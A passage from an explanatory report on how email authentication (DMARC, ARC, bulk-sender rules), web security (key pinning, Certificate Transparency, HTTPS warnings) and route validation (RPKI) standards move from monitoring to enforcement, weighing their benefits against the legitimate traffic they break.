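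Engineers also tried to fix the problem without rewriting anything. Under the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), each server that relays a message adds a signed record of the message's authentication results on arrival. The woodworkers' list could then attest that Anna's message had arrived with a valid signature from example.com, and Ben's provider could accept the message on that basis.

But Ben's provider has to decide whether to believe the list, because a spammer can also run a relay and sign a false statement that a forged message arrived with a valid signature. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) explains that receivers would have needed a system for rating the trustworthiness of thousands of relays, and that ten years of attempts to create one for the whole internet failed. The receivers that checked ARC instead used lists of approved relays, which worked between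 known partners but could not cover every forwarder. An ARC record also doesn't show what a relay changed, so Ben's provider can't distinguish an added footer from a substituted payment link.

ARC did prove useful inside single organisations, where the same people run all the servers. In a draft that an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group adopted in April 2026, Adams and Levine declare the wider experiment over and recommend against further deployment. They hope DKIM2, a successor to DKIM that the IETF is still developing, will work better.

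### The limits on p=reject in the current standard

The 2026 text of DMARC, RFC 9989, addresses the complaints of 2014. In section 7.4, Herr and Levine advise that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish p=reject. In internet standards, "should not" allows exceptions for good reasons. Before making one, they say, a domain owner should publish p=none for at least a month, then p=quarantine for an equally long period, and compare what happened to its mail in the two periods. An owner that then publishes p=reject should tell its users to stay off mailing lists or warn them that their posts may not arrive.

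For receivers, who must not refuse a message solely because of the published policy, section 7.4 sets out what to do instead. They should consider other evidence, such as the content of the message and the usual sending patterns of the domain, and if they have none, they must treat the message as if the policy were p=quarantine. (An earlier passage in the same document weakens this "must not" to "should not".)

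Herr and Levine acknowledge that few receivers make any allowance for relayed mail and few organisations consider how their policies affect it, and that "it is unlikely that any advice in this document will change that." One difficulty is that although a large provider can work out from its own traffic which servers are honest forwarders, as Martin and colleagues point out, a small one sees too little forwarded mail to do so. An owner considering p=reject should therefore assume that many receivers will refuse any mail that fails.

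### Key pinning, an enforcing standard that browsers withdrew

A mistake in HTTP Public Key Pinning could do more damage than one in a DMARC policy, making a whole website unreachable for its regular visitors rather than losing some mail.

The standard addressed a weakness in HTTPS. A browser recognises a genuine site by its certificate, and many certificate authorities can issue one, so an attacker who tricks any of them can obtain a certificate for somebody else's site. Key pinning let a site tell the browser, in a header, which cryptographic keys to accept from it in future. The browser stored these "pins" for a period the site set, and refused to connect if a later certificate matched none of them.

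If the site lost its keys or changed to a certificate outside the pinned set, browsers locked out its returning visitors. The owner couldn't send them a corrected header, because the browser had to accept the connection before it could read one. *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)*, published by Smashing Magazine, a well-known publication for web developers, describes a similar failure in which pinning made the magazine's own site unavailable to most visitors from 21 to 25 October 2016.

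Pinning also had a report-only header, and the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security information service, advised sites to start with it. But a report-only test compares the pins with the certificates a site uses at the time. It can't show that someone will lose a key the next year or that a certificate authority will change its own setup.

Google's Chrome team announced in October 2017 that it would remove public key pinning. Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, argued that site owners could not choose a reliably safe set of pins because browsers and certificate authorities made decisions outside their control. An attacker with a fraudulent certificate could also set hostile pins on a site that had never used pinning, though Palmer knew of no case where this had happened. In August 2016, only 375 of the million most popular sites enforced pins, and another 76 used the report-only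 version.

Some developers objected in the discussion that followed. One thought a standard like this needed ten or fifteen years to catch on. Another pointed out that Certificate Transparency, the system of public certificate logs that Palmer favoured, reveals a fraudulent certificate after it is issued but does not stop an attacker from using it. A third said the low uptake was unsurprising because most site operators fear going offline far more than interception.

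Chrome removed pinning by header in January 2019. Mozilla disabled it in Firefox that November, and Keeler (2019) explained in *intent to unship* that it had "proved to be too dangerous to use". Firefox kept enforcing a built-in list of pins for Mozilla's own sites and a few others, including Google, Facebook and Dropbox. These sites had arranged their pins directly with the browser maker, which small sites could hardly do.

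### Domains that can enforce at little cost

Most of the trouble with DMARC comes from mail that people write to each other. A domain that only sends receipts, bank alerts or password resets has no employees posting to mailing lists. If it signs its messages with DKIM so that they survive simple forwarding, it can publish p=reject and lose very little legitimate mail. Even Levine, in his angry 2014 post, granted that DMARC "works great" for bulk mail from companies.

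Martin and colleagues warn that exceptions for relayed mail may be undesirable when a message concerns a financial transaction or a medical record, because a forger could exploit the same exceptions.

Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2023), in *Forward Pass*, tested how real this danger was. They sent forged messages through accounts at 16 mail providers and four mailing-list services to other accounts of their own, and recorded which messages reached the inbox without a warning. Some forgeries succeeded because the imitated domain had a weak policy. For example, if an organisation ran mailing lists under a domain with p=none, a list could accept a forged post and resend it in a form that passed DMARC. About 10 per cent of .edu domains and 5 per cent of .gov domains were potentially open to this. Criminals had already used this method to spread phishing messages at the researchers' own institution.

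Other forgeries succeeded because Gmail and Outlook had relaxed their checks on mail relayed by large providers, to avoid blocking legitimate forwarded mail. As a result, mail impersonating domains with p=none reached inboxes at both, and mail impersonating domains with p=quarantine reached inboxes at Gmail. A policy of p=reject prevented this attack.

Outlook and four other providers put mail that failed authentication in the spam folder, even when the domain's owner had asked receivers to refuse it (p=reject). Combined with weaknesses in how some providers forwarded mail, this let attackers imitate domains whose owners had configured them correctly. More than 12 per cent of the 100,000 most popular domains were vulnerable to one such attack, including the US State Department's. Liu and colleagues therefore urged receivers to refuse failing mail whenever the owner asks for it. Microsoft,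 which runs Outlook, has since begun to do so.

Their advice only partly conflicts with Herr and Levine's rule that receivers without other evidence should fall back on quarantine. The attack required a provider to forward a failing message to somebody else, whereas the rule protects subscribers like Ben, who want the message in their own mailbox. A provider could put a suspicious message in its own user's spam folder and still decline to forward it. Hushmail, one of the affected providers, stopped forwarding mail that failed DMARC after the researchers reported the problem. Apple's iCloud did the same but made an exception for domains with p=none, so the fix did not protect those domains.

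### When monitoring is a reasonable place to stay

A domain owner has a good reason to stay at p=none if its users depend on mailing lists or forwarders that it cannot influence. This is often true of universities and of mail providers whose customers can email anyone. A company whose failures come from its own suppliers has a weaker reason, because it can get the suppliers to fix them.

Even a university should consider p=quarantine before choosing p=none. Herr and Levine's warning about mailing lists applies only to p=reject. Under p=quarantine, Ben's provider would accept Anna's post, though it would probably put it in his spam folder, so the list would receive no error and would not remove him. The university could also send its fee notices from a separate domain with p=reject. This helps less if the university is well known, since Martin and colleagues expect forgers to target all of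 a famous brand's active domains equally.

The value of enforcement also depends on how much forgery a domain faces. A folk-dance society that fraudsters don't imitate gains almost nothing from p=reject and may lose members' posts. Yahoo, by contrast, faced heavy abuse and had relatively few list users. Domain owners can judge which case is closer to their own only if they read their DMARC reports, so owners of the bare p=none records described earlier have no basis for arguing that enforcement would do more harm than good.

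Caution is also more reasonable when a mistake is hard to undo. A domain owner who regrets p=reject can edit one line in the DNS, and receivers will follow the new policy once their stored copies of the old one expire. A site that lost its pinned keys had no comparable fix, so a small site without securely stored spare keys was right not to enforce key pinning.

A good reason for staying at p=none can also stop applying. According to Herr and Levine, all mailing-list software has adopted some way of rewriting the From line since 2014. A domain owner that chose p=none that year to protect its users' list mail should test whether those users still need the protection.

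## How browser makers made HTTPS and certificate logging compulsory

A domain owner can leave its DMARC record at p=none for years and notice no difference in how receivers treat its mail. Website owners have less freedom to delay, because people reach their sites through browsers. A browser maker can put a warning next to the address of every site that ignores a standard, or stop the browser from opening those sites, without the owners' permission.

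Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many other websites, reported in *HTTPS or bust* that 56.62 per cent of Cloudflare's desktop requests in 2018 came from Google's Chrome. A warning in Chrome alone would therefore have reached about half of a typical site's desktop visitors. Over roughly ten years, Google used this position to push website owners into encrypting connections with HTTPS, and certificate authorities into recording every new certificate in public logs.

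### How the browser checks for logging

In 2011 a certificate authority wrongly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it against internet users in Iran (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, 2019). Certificate Transparency helps site owners discover such certificates.

Suppose the furniture maker orders a certificate for its web shop.

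1. The certificate authority draws up a preliminary version of the certificate and sends it to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, known as a signed certificate timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the certificate.
3. The authority puts the receipts into the final certificate, and the furniture maker installs it on its web server as usual.
4. When a customer visits the shop, the browser receives the certificate and checks the receipts' signatures against a list of logs that the browser maker recognises. It doesn't have to contact the logs, so a check typically takes about a thousandth of a second.
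5. If the receipts are missing or invalid, the browser shows a full-page warning instead of the shop.

Suppose a fraudster tricks another authority into issuing a certificate for the same shop. If the authority logs the certificate, the furniture maker can find it in the log and ask the authority to revoke it. If the authority doesn't log it, the certificate has no receipts and the browser rejects it.

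A log operator could in theory sign a receipt and then never publish the certificate. To make this harder, Chrome's 2018 policy required between two and five receipts, including at least one from a log run by Google and one from a log run by another operator. An attacker would have had to corrupt both operators to hide a certificate.

The web server can also send the receipts separately from the certificate. Large hosting companies favoured this method, and in one week of early 2018 it delivered 48 per cent of the receipts that reached Chrome. Most owners of smaller sites did not have to do anything about receipts, because their certificate authority or hosting company handled them.

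### Three groups of certificates

Google began with extended-validation certificates, which authorities issue after extra checks on the organisation behind a site. Chrome used to display that organisation's name beside the address. From January 2015 it left the name out if the certificate lacked valid receipts, but the page still opened normally.

Some of these certificates were already in the logs but had no receipts attached. Google built a list of them into Chrome so that the browser would still display their owners' names. The list protected more than 70 per cent of connections with extended-validation certificates at first and about 7 per cent a year later, and Google removed it in 2017. Largely because of the list, the share of these connections that lost the name display never rose above 4 per cent.

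The next group of certificates came from a single company, Symantec. In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without authorisation. Symantec investigated and reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Google then found several more questionable certificates using only the public logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). A second audit at Symantec found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

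Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. Chrome would now reject an unlogged certificate as untrusted, a harsher penalty than in 2015, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, a guide for site operators and developers.

In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting all certificates from Symantec's existing system. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a notice from the open-source project behind Chrome, lists the order in which Chrome rejected them: first those issued after 1 December 2017, then those issued before June 2016, and finally the rest. Symantec had to start logging certificates in June 2016, so among the older certificates, Chrome first rejected those issued before logging was compulsory.

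In October 2016 Google announced that it wanted every new public certificate to be logged from October 2017. Over the following months it collected objections, including at a two-day conference with 55 participants, and in April 2017 it postponed the deadline by six months. *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (Sleevi, 2017) gives three reasons for the delay: other browser makers were working on their own support, log operators and server developers needed time to prepare, and large organisations wanted ways to manage the change on their own computers.

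The final rule covered certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Chrome began enforcing it in late July. Older certificates stayed valid without receipts until they expired, so their owners didn't have to replace them early, but a dishonest authority could evade the rule by backdating a new certificate. Organisations could also switch the check off for their own internal certificates, as O'Brien (2018) told certificate authorities in *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*.

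### How much the logging rule broke

In the week to 2 September 2018, the logging requirement applied to 42.6 per cent of Chrome's HTTPS connections, and 99.5 per cent of those complied. Chrome therefore blocked roughly one HTTPS connection in 500 because it lacked valid receipts. Many of the blocked connections would have been for a picture or a tracking script, whose absence a visitor might not notice.

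Most of the preparation happened before the general rule took effect. In early February 2018, 63.2 per cent of connections already satisfied Chrome's policy, although only 15 per cent had to. One reason is that Cloudflare logged the certificates of all the sites it served, whether or not any browser required it. Its certificates accounted for 42.4 per cent of the compliant sites among the 10,000 most popular. At most about half of the compliant sites had a certificate that suggests pressure from Chrome, either because Google already required logging or because the issuing authority was preparing for the general rule.

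The failures affected a small group of sites. Error reports that users had agreed to share covered 9,649 websites in the September week, up from 119 in a week shortly before the general rule took effect. None of the ten sites that caused the most errors had any receipts, and eight belonged to governments. According to Google's guide, government-run certificate authorities were the most likely to ignore the requirement.

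Users often ignored the warnings too. They clicked through 49.0 per cent of the logging errors, compared with 28.2 per cent of all the certificate errors that Chrome let them bypass. Some switched browsers instead, including one person who wrote on a Google help forum, "I had to download another browser, which im starting to like."

Even so, site owners had reason to worry. If half of Chrome's users turned back, and Chrome accounted for 57 per cent of desktop traffic, a site without receipts would lose very roughly 29 per cent of its desktop visits. This estimate ignores people who returned in a different browser, but few businesses would accept even half that loss when they could ask their certificate authority for a replacement certificate.

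Six of this study's eight authors worked at Google, and outsiders can't repeat its measurements from Chrome's usage statistics. An earlier study by Amann and colleagues also found wide adoption using independent scans, but those scans couldn't show how often users saw an error.

### From a label to a request for permission

HTTPS was harder to require than logging because every site owner had to adopt it. In 2015 only 30 to 45 per cent of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS, so blocking the rest would have made most of the web unreachable.

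Browser makers first encouraged sites to adopt HTTPS by reserving features for it. By 2018 more than ten Chrome features worked only on HTTPS pages, and Mozilla had announced that all new Firefox features would also require HTTPS, according to DigiCert's *On July 24th, the most widely used web browser started labeling every HTTP page as "Not Secure"*. DigiCert sells certificates, so it stood to gain from the change. This approach put pressure only on sites that wanted the reserved features, so a shop with a plain catalogue could keep using HTTP.

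Chrome had long marked HTTP pages with a neutral symbol. In *Moving Towards a More Secure Web*, Emily Schechter (2016) argued that this symbol misrepresented the pages' lack of security. Studies had shown that people don't see a missing padlock as a warning. They also stop noticing warnings that appear too often, so Google introduced the "Not secure" label in stages.

| Date | Pages affected | What Chrome does |
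|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | HTTP pages with password or card fields | Shows "Not secure" |
| October 2017 | HTTP pages where the user types data, and all HTTP pages in private browsing | Shows "Not secure" |
| July 2018 | All HTTP pages | Shows "Not secure" |
| October 2018 | HTTP pages where the user enters data | Turns the label red |
| April 2026 | Public HTTP sites, for users of an optional protection mode | Asks before connecting |
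| September to October 2026 | Public HTTP sites, for all users | Asks before connecting |

Schechter (2017) reported in *Next steps toward more connection security* that, three months after the first stage, the share of desktop visits that went to HTTP pages with password or card fields had fallen by 23 per cent. By July 2018, 83 of the 100 most popular sites used HTTPS by default, up from 37, according to Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*.

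The label can't explain all of this, because HTTPS was already spreading before 2017 and free automated certificates were making it cheaper over the same years. The 23 per cent fall is the most direct evidence of the label's effect because it concerns the pages Google had just labelled, but Schechter doesn't compare it with the change on unlabelled pages.

HTTPS use in Chrome reached 95 to 99 per cent of page visits around 2020 and then largely stopped growing (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, *HTTPS by default*, 2025). Most of the remaining HTTP visits went to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router at 192.168.0.1. Thousands of routers share that address, so no authority can certify that one person owns it. When visits to private addresses are excluded, the HTTPS share rises from 84 to nearly 97 per cent on Linux and from 95 to 98 per cent on Windows.

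Public sites had less reason to keep using HTTP. Many used it only for an instant, to redirect the visitor to an HTTPS page. The redirect happens too quickly for Chrome to display a label, but an attacker on the same network can still intercept that first unencrypted request and send the visitor somewhere else. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP visits and found that moving away from HTTP was not especially hard for many of them. Nobody had paid attention to it, as with the bare DMARC records that nobody has revisited.

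Google therefore decided that Chrome should ask users for permission before opening a public HTTP site. Users had been able to turn on this setting since 2022. In 2025 Google turned it on for a small percentage of other users to find out how annoying the warnings would be. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and a user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three.

These rates were low partly because of two exceptions. Chrome doesn't ask about private addresses, and once a user has approved a site, it asks again only after two weeks without a visit. Users can also turn the setting off.

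Google planned to enable the setting in April 2026, with Chrome 147, for the more than a billion people who use Enhanced Safe Browsing, and in October, with Chrome 154, for everyone. The Japanese software news site 窓の杜 reported in *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026) that Google had begun releasing Chrome 154 slightly early, on 22 September. On 21 October, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the setting was on by default for all users.

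Early figures from the rollout are at least as good as those from the trial. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nearly 95 per cent of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1 per cent see three or more. Warning rates on phones are lower still. It is too early to know how many of the remaining HTTP sites will switch, and visitors can still choose to continue past the warning. But customers can now see the problem when a site owner neglects a redirect.

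### Monitoring with an end date

Google also ran a monitoring phase before it enforced either standard. Chrome was recording how many connections had valid receipts in its usage statistics years before it required them for all new certificates. Google read its own figures and set the enforcement date for everyone else, whereas with DMARC the domain owner has to read the reports and choose a date.

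The deadlines had a visible effect. Certificate authorities had known since September 2013 that extended-validation certificates would need receipts, but most waited until the month before the January 2015 deadline to start adding them. The share of Chrome traffic with receipts barely moved for much of 2017, then rose as the general deadline approached in 2018.

Applying the logging rule only to new certificates avoided problems for most existing sites. Google's earlier rule against SHA-1, an outdated method of signing certificates, had made site owners replace certificates they were already using. SHA-1 certificates caused 9.4 per cent of all Chrome's certificate errors in the two months after the browser began showing full-page warnings for them. Logging failures caused 3.4 per cent about five weeks after the general logging rule took effect. The comparison is rough because the figures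 cover different periods and rules, but the lower share for logging is what one would expect.

Starting with a single authority also limited the effect of a mistake that could have blocked far more sites if it had happened across many authorities at once. Symantec had let customers leave full domain names out of the logs, an option meant for internal addresses. Several large public websites selected it by accident, and Chrome rejected their certificates when it began checking in autumn 2016. Logging problems then made up 1.2 per cent of Chrome's certificate errors, which fell to 0.3 per cent five weeks later, after most of the sites had corrected the setting.

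Before the 2018 deadline, Google surveyed the authorities about their readiness. In the discussion after O'Brien's notice, Doug Beattie of the authority GlobalSign wrote that some of its receipts were invalid because its software had listed details in a different order in the final certificate. GlobalSign had time to fix this before the deadline. Beattie asked Google to publish a list of other faulty certificates because their issuers might not know about the faults.

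Google never tested a rollout without these precautions, so it's unclear how much each one contributed. Stark and colleagues attribute much of the success to how few companies had to act. One certificate authority could add receipts for all its customers, whereas key pinning depended on each site owner configuring it correctly.

### Why the same method does not fit CSP

Browser makers have never required ordinary websites to have a content security policy. If a site has none, the page loads as usual and the visitor sees no warning.

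A CSP requirement would be much harder to design than the logging requirement. A certificate authority can add receipts without knowing anything about the furniture maker's shop. Outsiders can't safely write the company's CSP because they don't know which payment forms and other scripts its pages need, and sometimes the company doesn't know either.

The browser would also have trouble checking whether a policy protects the site. It can verify a receipt's signature, but a valid CSP can still allow almost any script to run. Requiring a strict policy would break many sites, but if Chrome accepted any policy, many site owners would probably copy a permissive one, as domain owners seem to have done with bare DMARC records.

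Most sites still have no CSP, so a warning about missing policies would appear constantly. Google waited until nearly all visits to public pages used HTTPS before it made Chrome ask users for permission to load a page without it. A browser maker could start with a narrower group of pages, as Google did with password pages, but it would still need a way to distinguish policies that protect users from those that don't.

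### Rules set by a few companies

The objection to this approach is that a private company wrote rules for the web that the affected businesses and governments could not refuse. According to TuneTheWeb's opinion piece *Thoughts on Google versus Symantec*, Symantec was one of the three largest certificate authorities and strongly objected when Google proposed to restrict trust in its certificates. Chrome stopped trusting its certificates despite the objection.

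Some of the rules also required choosing between competing interests. Several organisations wanted to log certificates without revealing the names of their internal servers. Google refused, arguing that attackers and careless authorities could use the same option to hide. That is a reasonable security argument, but organisations that gave privacy more weight had to change how they obtained certificates or managed their computers.

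The logging policy made other companies' websites depend on Google's logs. If Chrome had disqualified one particular Google log and one Symantec log in February 2018, 458 of the 10,000 most popular sites would have had certificates that no longer met its policy. Stark and colleagues acknowledge that Certificate Transparency relied heavily on large sponsors and might not have spread without them.

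Google's defenders can point out that it moved the logging deadline after consulting the people affected. *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) describes a plan settled "after significant debate" on a public mailing list, and Chromium calls the removal of Symantec a consensus among several browser makers. Stark and colleagues add that the first browser to enforce a rule takes a commercial risk, because users who can't open a site may switch to a competitor.

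Browser makers can't avoid these decisions by doing nothing. They have to choose which certificate authorities to trust, and even a neutral symbol on an unencrypted page gives visitors a false impression of its security.

These replies answer the charge of recklessness better than the charge of unaccountable power. Competition discourages Google from breaking popular sites, but it does little to protect a small group of site owners whose visitors barely affect Chrome's market share. Consultation helps those owners only if Google chooses to consult and they hear about it in time.

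Google still uses this power, sometimes less gradually. Its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December 2026, announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authority keys that use ECDSA P-256 from 15 March 2027, as part of a faster move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Site owners have 102 days' notice, and existing certificates are not exempt. Google has contacted the authorities that use these keys, but each affected site's owner or hosting company must still install a replacement certificate. Owners who miss the announcement may first learn of the change from customers who have seen a full-page warning.

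## How mail providers and network carriers refuse non-compliant traffic

Google has similar power over email. Messages to Gmail users must pass through Gmail's servers, and Google can refuse them regardless of what policy the sender has published. On 3 October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced requirements for bulk senders. The industry's anti-abuse group, M3AAWG, summed them up as "No Auth, No Entry" in *New Minimum Requirements for Sending Bulk Mail to Gmail and Yahoo*.

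*New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) defines a bulk sender as one that sends more than 5,000 messages to Gmail addresses in a day. Since February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have required bulk senders to set up both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, and align the domain in the From line with the SPF or DKIM domain. Bulk senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click and keep the share of their messages reported as spam below 0.3 per cent. Smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM.

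According to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google counts mail from a primary domain and its subdomains together and permanently treats a domain as a bulk sender once it reaches the threshold. Yahoo has similar requirements but declines to specify a threshold in its *FAQs*, presumably to keep senders from staying just below it.

Both companies accept p=none. Google's own gmail.com was at p=none when it announced the rules, though it planned to move to p=quarantine in 2024.

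Microsoft followed in April 2025 with rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail. It also accepts p=none. Under Microsoft's *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders*, failing messages would go to the junk folder from 5 May and be rejected from some later date. In the last week of April, Microsoft decided to reject them straight away instead, to avoid confusion about why they were in the junk folder, according to a statement quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*.

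### From delayed mail to refused mail

Google raised its penalties more slowly. At first Gmail returned temporary errors for a small portion of the failing messages. The sending server normally retries after such an error, so the message arrives late, and the administrator can see from the error code which requirement it failed. An administrator can ignore DMARC reports for years, but delayed newsletters soon lead to complaints from the marketing department.

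| From | Provider | Treatment of bulk mail that fails authentication |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gmail | Temporary errors for a small portion |
| February 2024 | Yahoo | Spam folder or rejection, introduced gradually |
| April 2024 | Gmail | Gradual start of rejections |
| May 2025 | Outlook.com | Rejection |
| November 2025 | Gmail | More temporary and permanent rejections |

A missing DMARC record carries a much lighter penalty than failing SPF, DKIM or alignment, which can send messages to the spam folder or get them refused outright. In 2024 Google promised not to enforce the DMARC record requirement before June, four months after the rules took effect. In its current table of penalties, the only consequence for senders without a record is that they get no help with delivery problems. Google's list of error codes includes a temporary error for a missing record but no permanent one.

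Suppose the furniture maker's newsletter goes to 6,000 Gmail subscribers in one morning. Gmail will then permanently treat example.com as a bulk sender. The supplier still has not fixed its signature, so the newsletter fails alignment, and Gmail can now reject it even though the company's policy is p=none.

The furniture maker therefore has to make the repair it had been putting off. Once the supplier signs with a key for example.com, moving to p=reject is much less risky. Some risk remains because Google's bulk rules cover only personal Gmail accounts. An old machine that emails delivery notes to business customers on Google Workspace, the paid version, could still be failing authentication without penalty.

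The rules may also stop some forgeries. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* applies the requirements to all messages that use a domain once it has crossed the threshold. A forged message from accounts@example.com should then be rejected too, even if the domain's own policy is p=none. EasyDMARC's *Outlook's new email authentication requirements for high-volume senders* interprets the rule the same way. Domains below the threshold don't get this protection, and neither do recipients whose provider has no such rule.

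### Google's results

Google told Forbes in October 2024 that Gmail users were being sent 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024. It also said that 50 per cent more bulk senders were following best security practices. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reproduces these figures.

If the first two figures cover the same period, about 408 billion unauthenticated messages would have arrived without the change, and 143 billion still did. The reduction is roughly a billion a day. For comparison, Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023.

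Google had already reported that Gmail users received 75 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages after it began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. Gmail could have produced that whole fall by refusing mail. The 2024 figure counts messages sent to Gmail users rather than messages they received, so more of that fall probably reflects changes that senders made.

Outsiders can't check either figure, and a drop in unauthenticated messages doesn't necessarily mean less fraud, because scammers can authenticate mail from their own domains. But the rules did get senders to authenticate much more of their mail, which was the main technical goal.

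### Do operators stop at the level a mandate checks?

The rules did far less to increase DMARC enforcement. In EasyDMARC's counts, the number of records rose quickly after 2023, but the share set to enforce stayed about the same. Berezin argues that the rules required only having a record and that a large part of the internet "stopped precisely there".

The number of enforcing domains also rose, so many owners went beyond what Google and Yahoo required. Operators therefore don't always stop at the level a mandate checks, although the evidence above suggests that they do. It is harder to establish whether the mandate helped those owners go further, and what the newcomers would have done under a stricter one.

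The share could have stayed flat because many small organisations joined at once. Valimail counted 2.5 million domains that adopted authentication or a DMARC policy in the first 60 days of 2024, and only a little over half a million of them were among the ten million most popular. Owners of less popular domains enforce less often, so their arrival could hide steady progress among earlier adopters.

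Many small senders may not have known what the rules required. In a survey by the email delivery company Mailgun, 36.9 per cent of senders were unfamiliar with them.

The records without a reporting address, which account for about half the net growth in EasyDMARC's count of valid records between 2023 and 2026, are harder to explain as the start of a normal rollout. A few of these domains may enforce without wanting reports, for example because they send no mail. Most of the others can't be working toward enforcement in the way the standard describes.

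The 2024 adopters have also had time to move from monitoring to enforcement. Growth in records slowed to 9 per cent in the year to early 2026, so new records no longer had such a large effect on the share at enforcement. If most of the 2024 adopters had been making the move, that share should have begun to recover, but Berezin found it still falling in July 2026.

Settling this would require following the domains that published their first record in early 2024 and comparing the bulk senders among them with the rest. The DNS archives that Berezin uses go back to 2016 and could show how the domains' records changed. The mail providers would have to identify the bulk senders, since only they know which domains crossed the threshold.

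Until then, it is reasonable to infer only that operators did what the providers checked, and that the mandate did not clearly speed up enforcement beyond that level. Senders also reacted to the announcement well before they faced any penalty for a missing record, since the owners of Valimail's 2.5 million domains acted months before June 2024. Google and Yahoo might therefore have achieved more by also announcing a date for p=quarantine. But that requirement would have been much harder to meet, and some senders would have had good reasons to resist it.

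Neither company has announced such a date. Palisade, the firm Chenard runs, checked Yahoo's requirements in July 2026 and found that p=none was still enough. Yahoo does require p=quarantine or p=reject for one optional benefit, the display of a sender's logo beside its messages.

### Signing a route

Network carriers face a similar choice about internet traffic routes. Each of the internet's tens of thousands of networks announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and the neighbours pass the announcements on. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which carries these announcements, does not check whether a network has any right to the addresses. If a network announces somebody else's block, through a typing error or to steal traffic, other networks may start sending it data meant for the real holder.

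The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets networks check this. Suppose the company that hosts the furniture maker's web shop has the network number 64500.

1. The hosting company signs a record stating that network 64500 may announce its block of addresses. The record, called a Route Origin Authorization, can also limit how small a piece of the block the network may announce separately.
2. A carrier runs software that downloads these records from public stores, verifies the signatures, and passes the results to its routers.
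3. When an announcement arrives, the router compares it with the records. It is valid if the block, its size and the originating network match a record. It is invalid if a record covers the block but none matches.
4. If no record covers the block, the result is "not found", and carriers normally accept the route.

The fourth result lets carriers start filtering before everyone has signed. Email receivers had no equivalent for unsigned mail when Ozment and Schechter described Bob's problem with Alice.

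*Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a carrier can choose to reject an invalid route, rank it below others or accept it as before. A carrier that validates routes but still accepts invalid ones is in monitor-only mode.

Ranking invalid routes lower instead of rejecting them fails against a common kind of hijack. Suppose the hosting company announces a block of 1,024 addresses and an attacker announces 256 of them. Routers always use the most specific route available for an address, so traffic for those 256 addresses goes to the attacker. The low rank makes no difference because routers only compare ranks between routes for the same block, and the attacker's route is the only one for the smaller block.

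### Why carriers validated routes and still accepted bad ones

Most networks find signing much easier than filtering. In February 2026, 60.3 per cent of routes under IPv4, the older and more widely used addressing system, were signed and valid, but only 26.6 per cent of measurement points were behind networks that filtered. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from the registry that allocates addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, attributes the gap to operators' fear of dropping legitimate traffic. It advises operators to start in monitor-only mode, then block some invalid routes, and finally block all of them.

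Signing has spread further since then. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes how China's national registry issued records so quickly that the country's signed share rose from 4 to 81 per cent between April and July 2026. One registry working with a few huge carriers could do this within months. The increase is weak evidence about whether those carriers reject other networks' invalid routes.

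The fear of blocking legitimate traffic has a factual basis. On any given day in 2023 and the first half of 2024, more than 6,000 announced blocks were invalid, according to an analysis described by CableLabs, the cable industry's research organisation. The Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* presents research that traced more than 96 per cent of the invalid blocks it examined to misconfigurations with identifiable causes. In some cases, a provider announces a block on a customer's behalf, but the signed record names only the customer's network. A filter treats these legitimate announcements the same way as a hijack.

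A carrier that drops them first is also at a commercial disadvantage, because its customers lose contact with some destinations that a competitor's customers can still reach. *SoK* (2024), a review of RPKI research, describes deployment as circular, with operators holding back because too few others have adopted it.

### AT&T and the carriers that followed

On 11 February 2019 the American carrier AT&T announced that it was dropping all invalid routes from its peers, the networks with which it exchanges traffic as an equal. Borkenhagen (2019) wrote in *AT&T/as7018 now drops invalid prefixes from peers* that AT&T still accepted invalid routes from its customers, "at least for now", but was warning them that fewer and fewer networks would accept those routes.

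The damage was small for a company of AT&T's size. AT&T had dropped about 5,000 invalid blocks, but roughly half of those lay inside larger blocks with acceptable routes, so traffic could still reach them. Borkenhagen told other operators who asked that all the invalid routes had carried only a couple of gigabits per second nationwide, and he mentioned a few reports of lost connections.

These figures were useful because they came from a carrier that had switched filtering on. Another operator could measure its own traffic to invalid routes in the same way before deciding. Filtering still looks worthwhile. Tian and colleagues examined 3,838 invalid blocks in IPv6, the newer addressing system, on 30 June 2026. For two thirds of them, the same network also announced an acceptable route covering a larger block. If a carrier drops the invalid route in those cases, traffic can still reach the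 network, though perhaps by a longer path.

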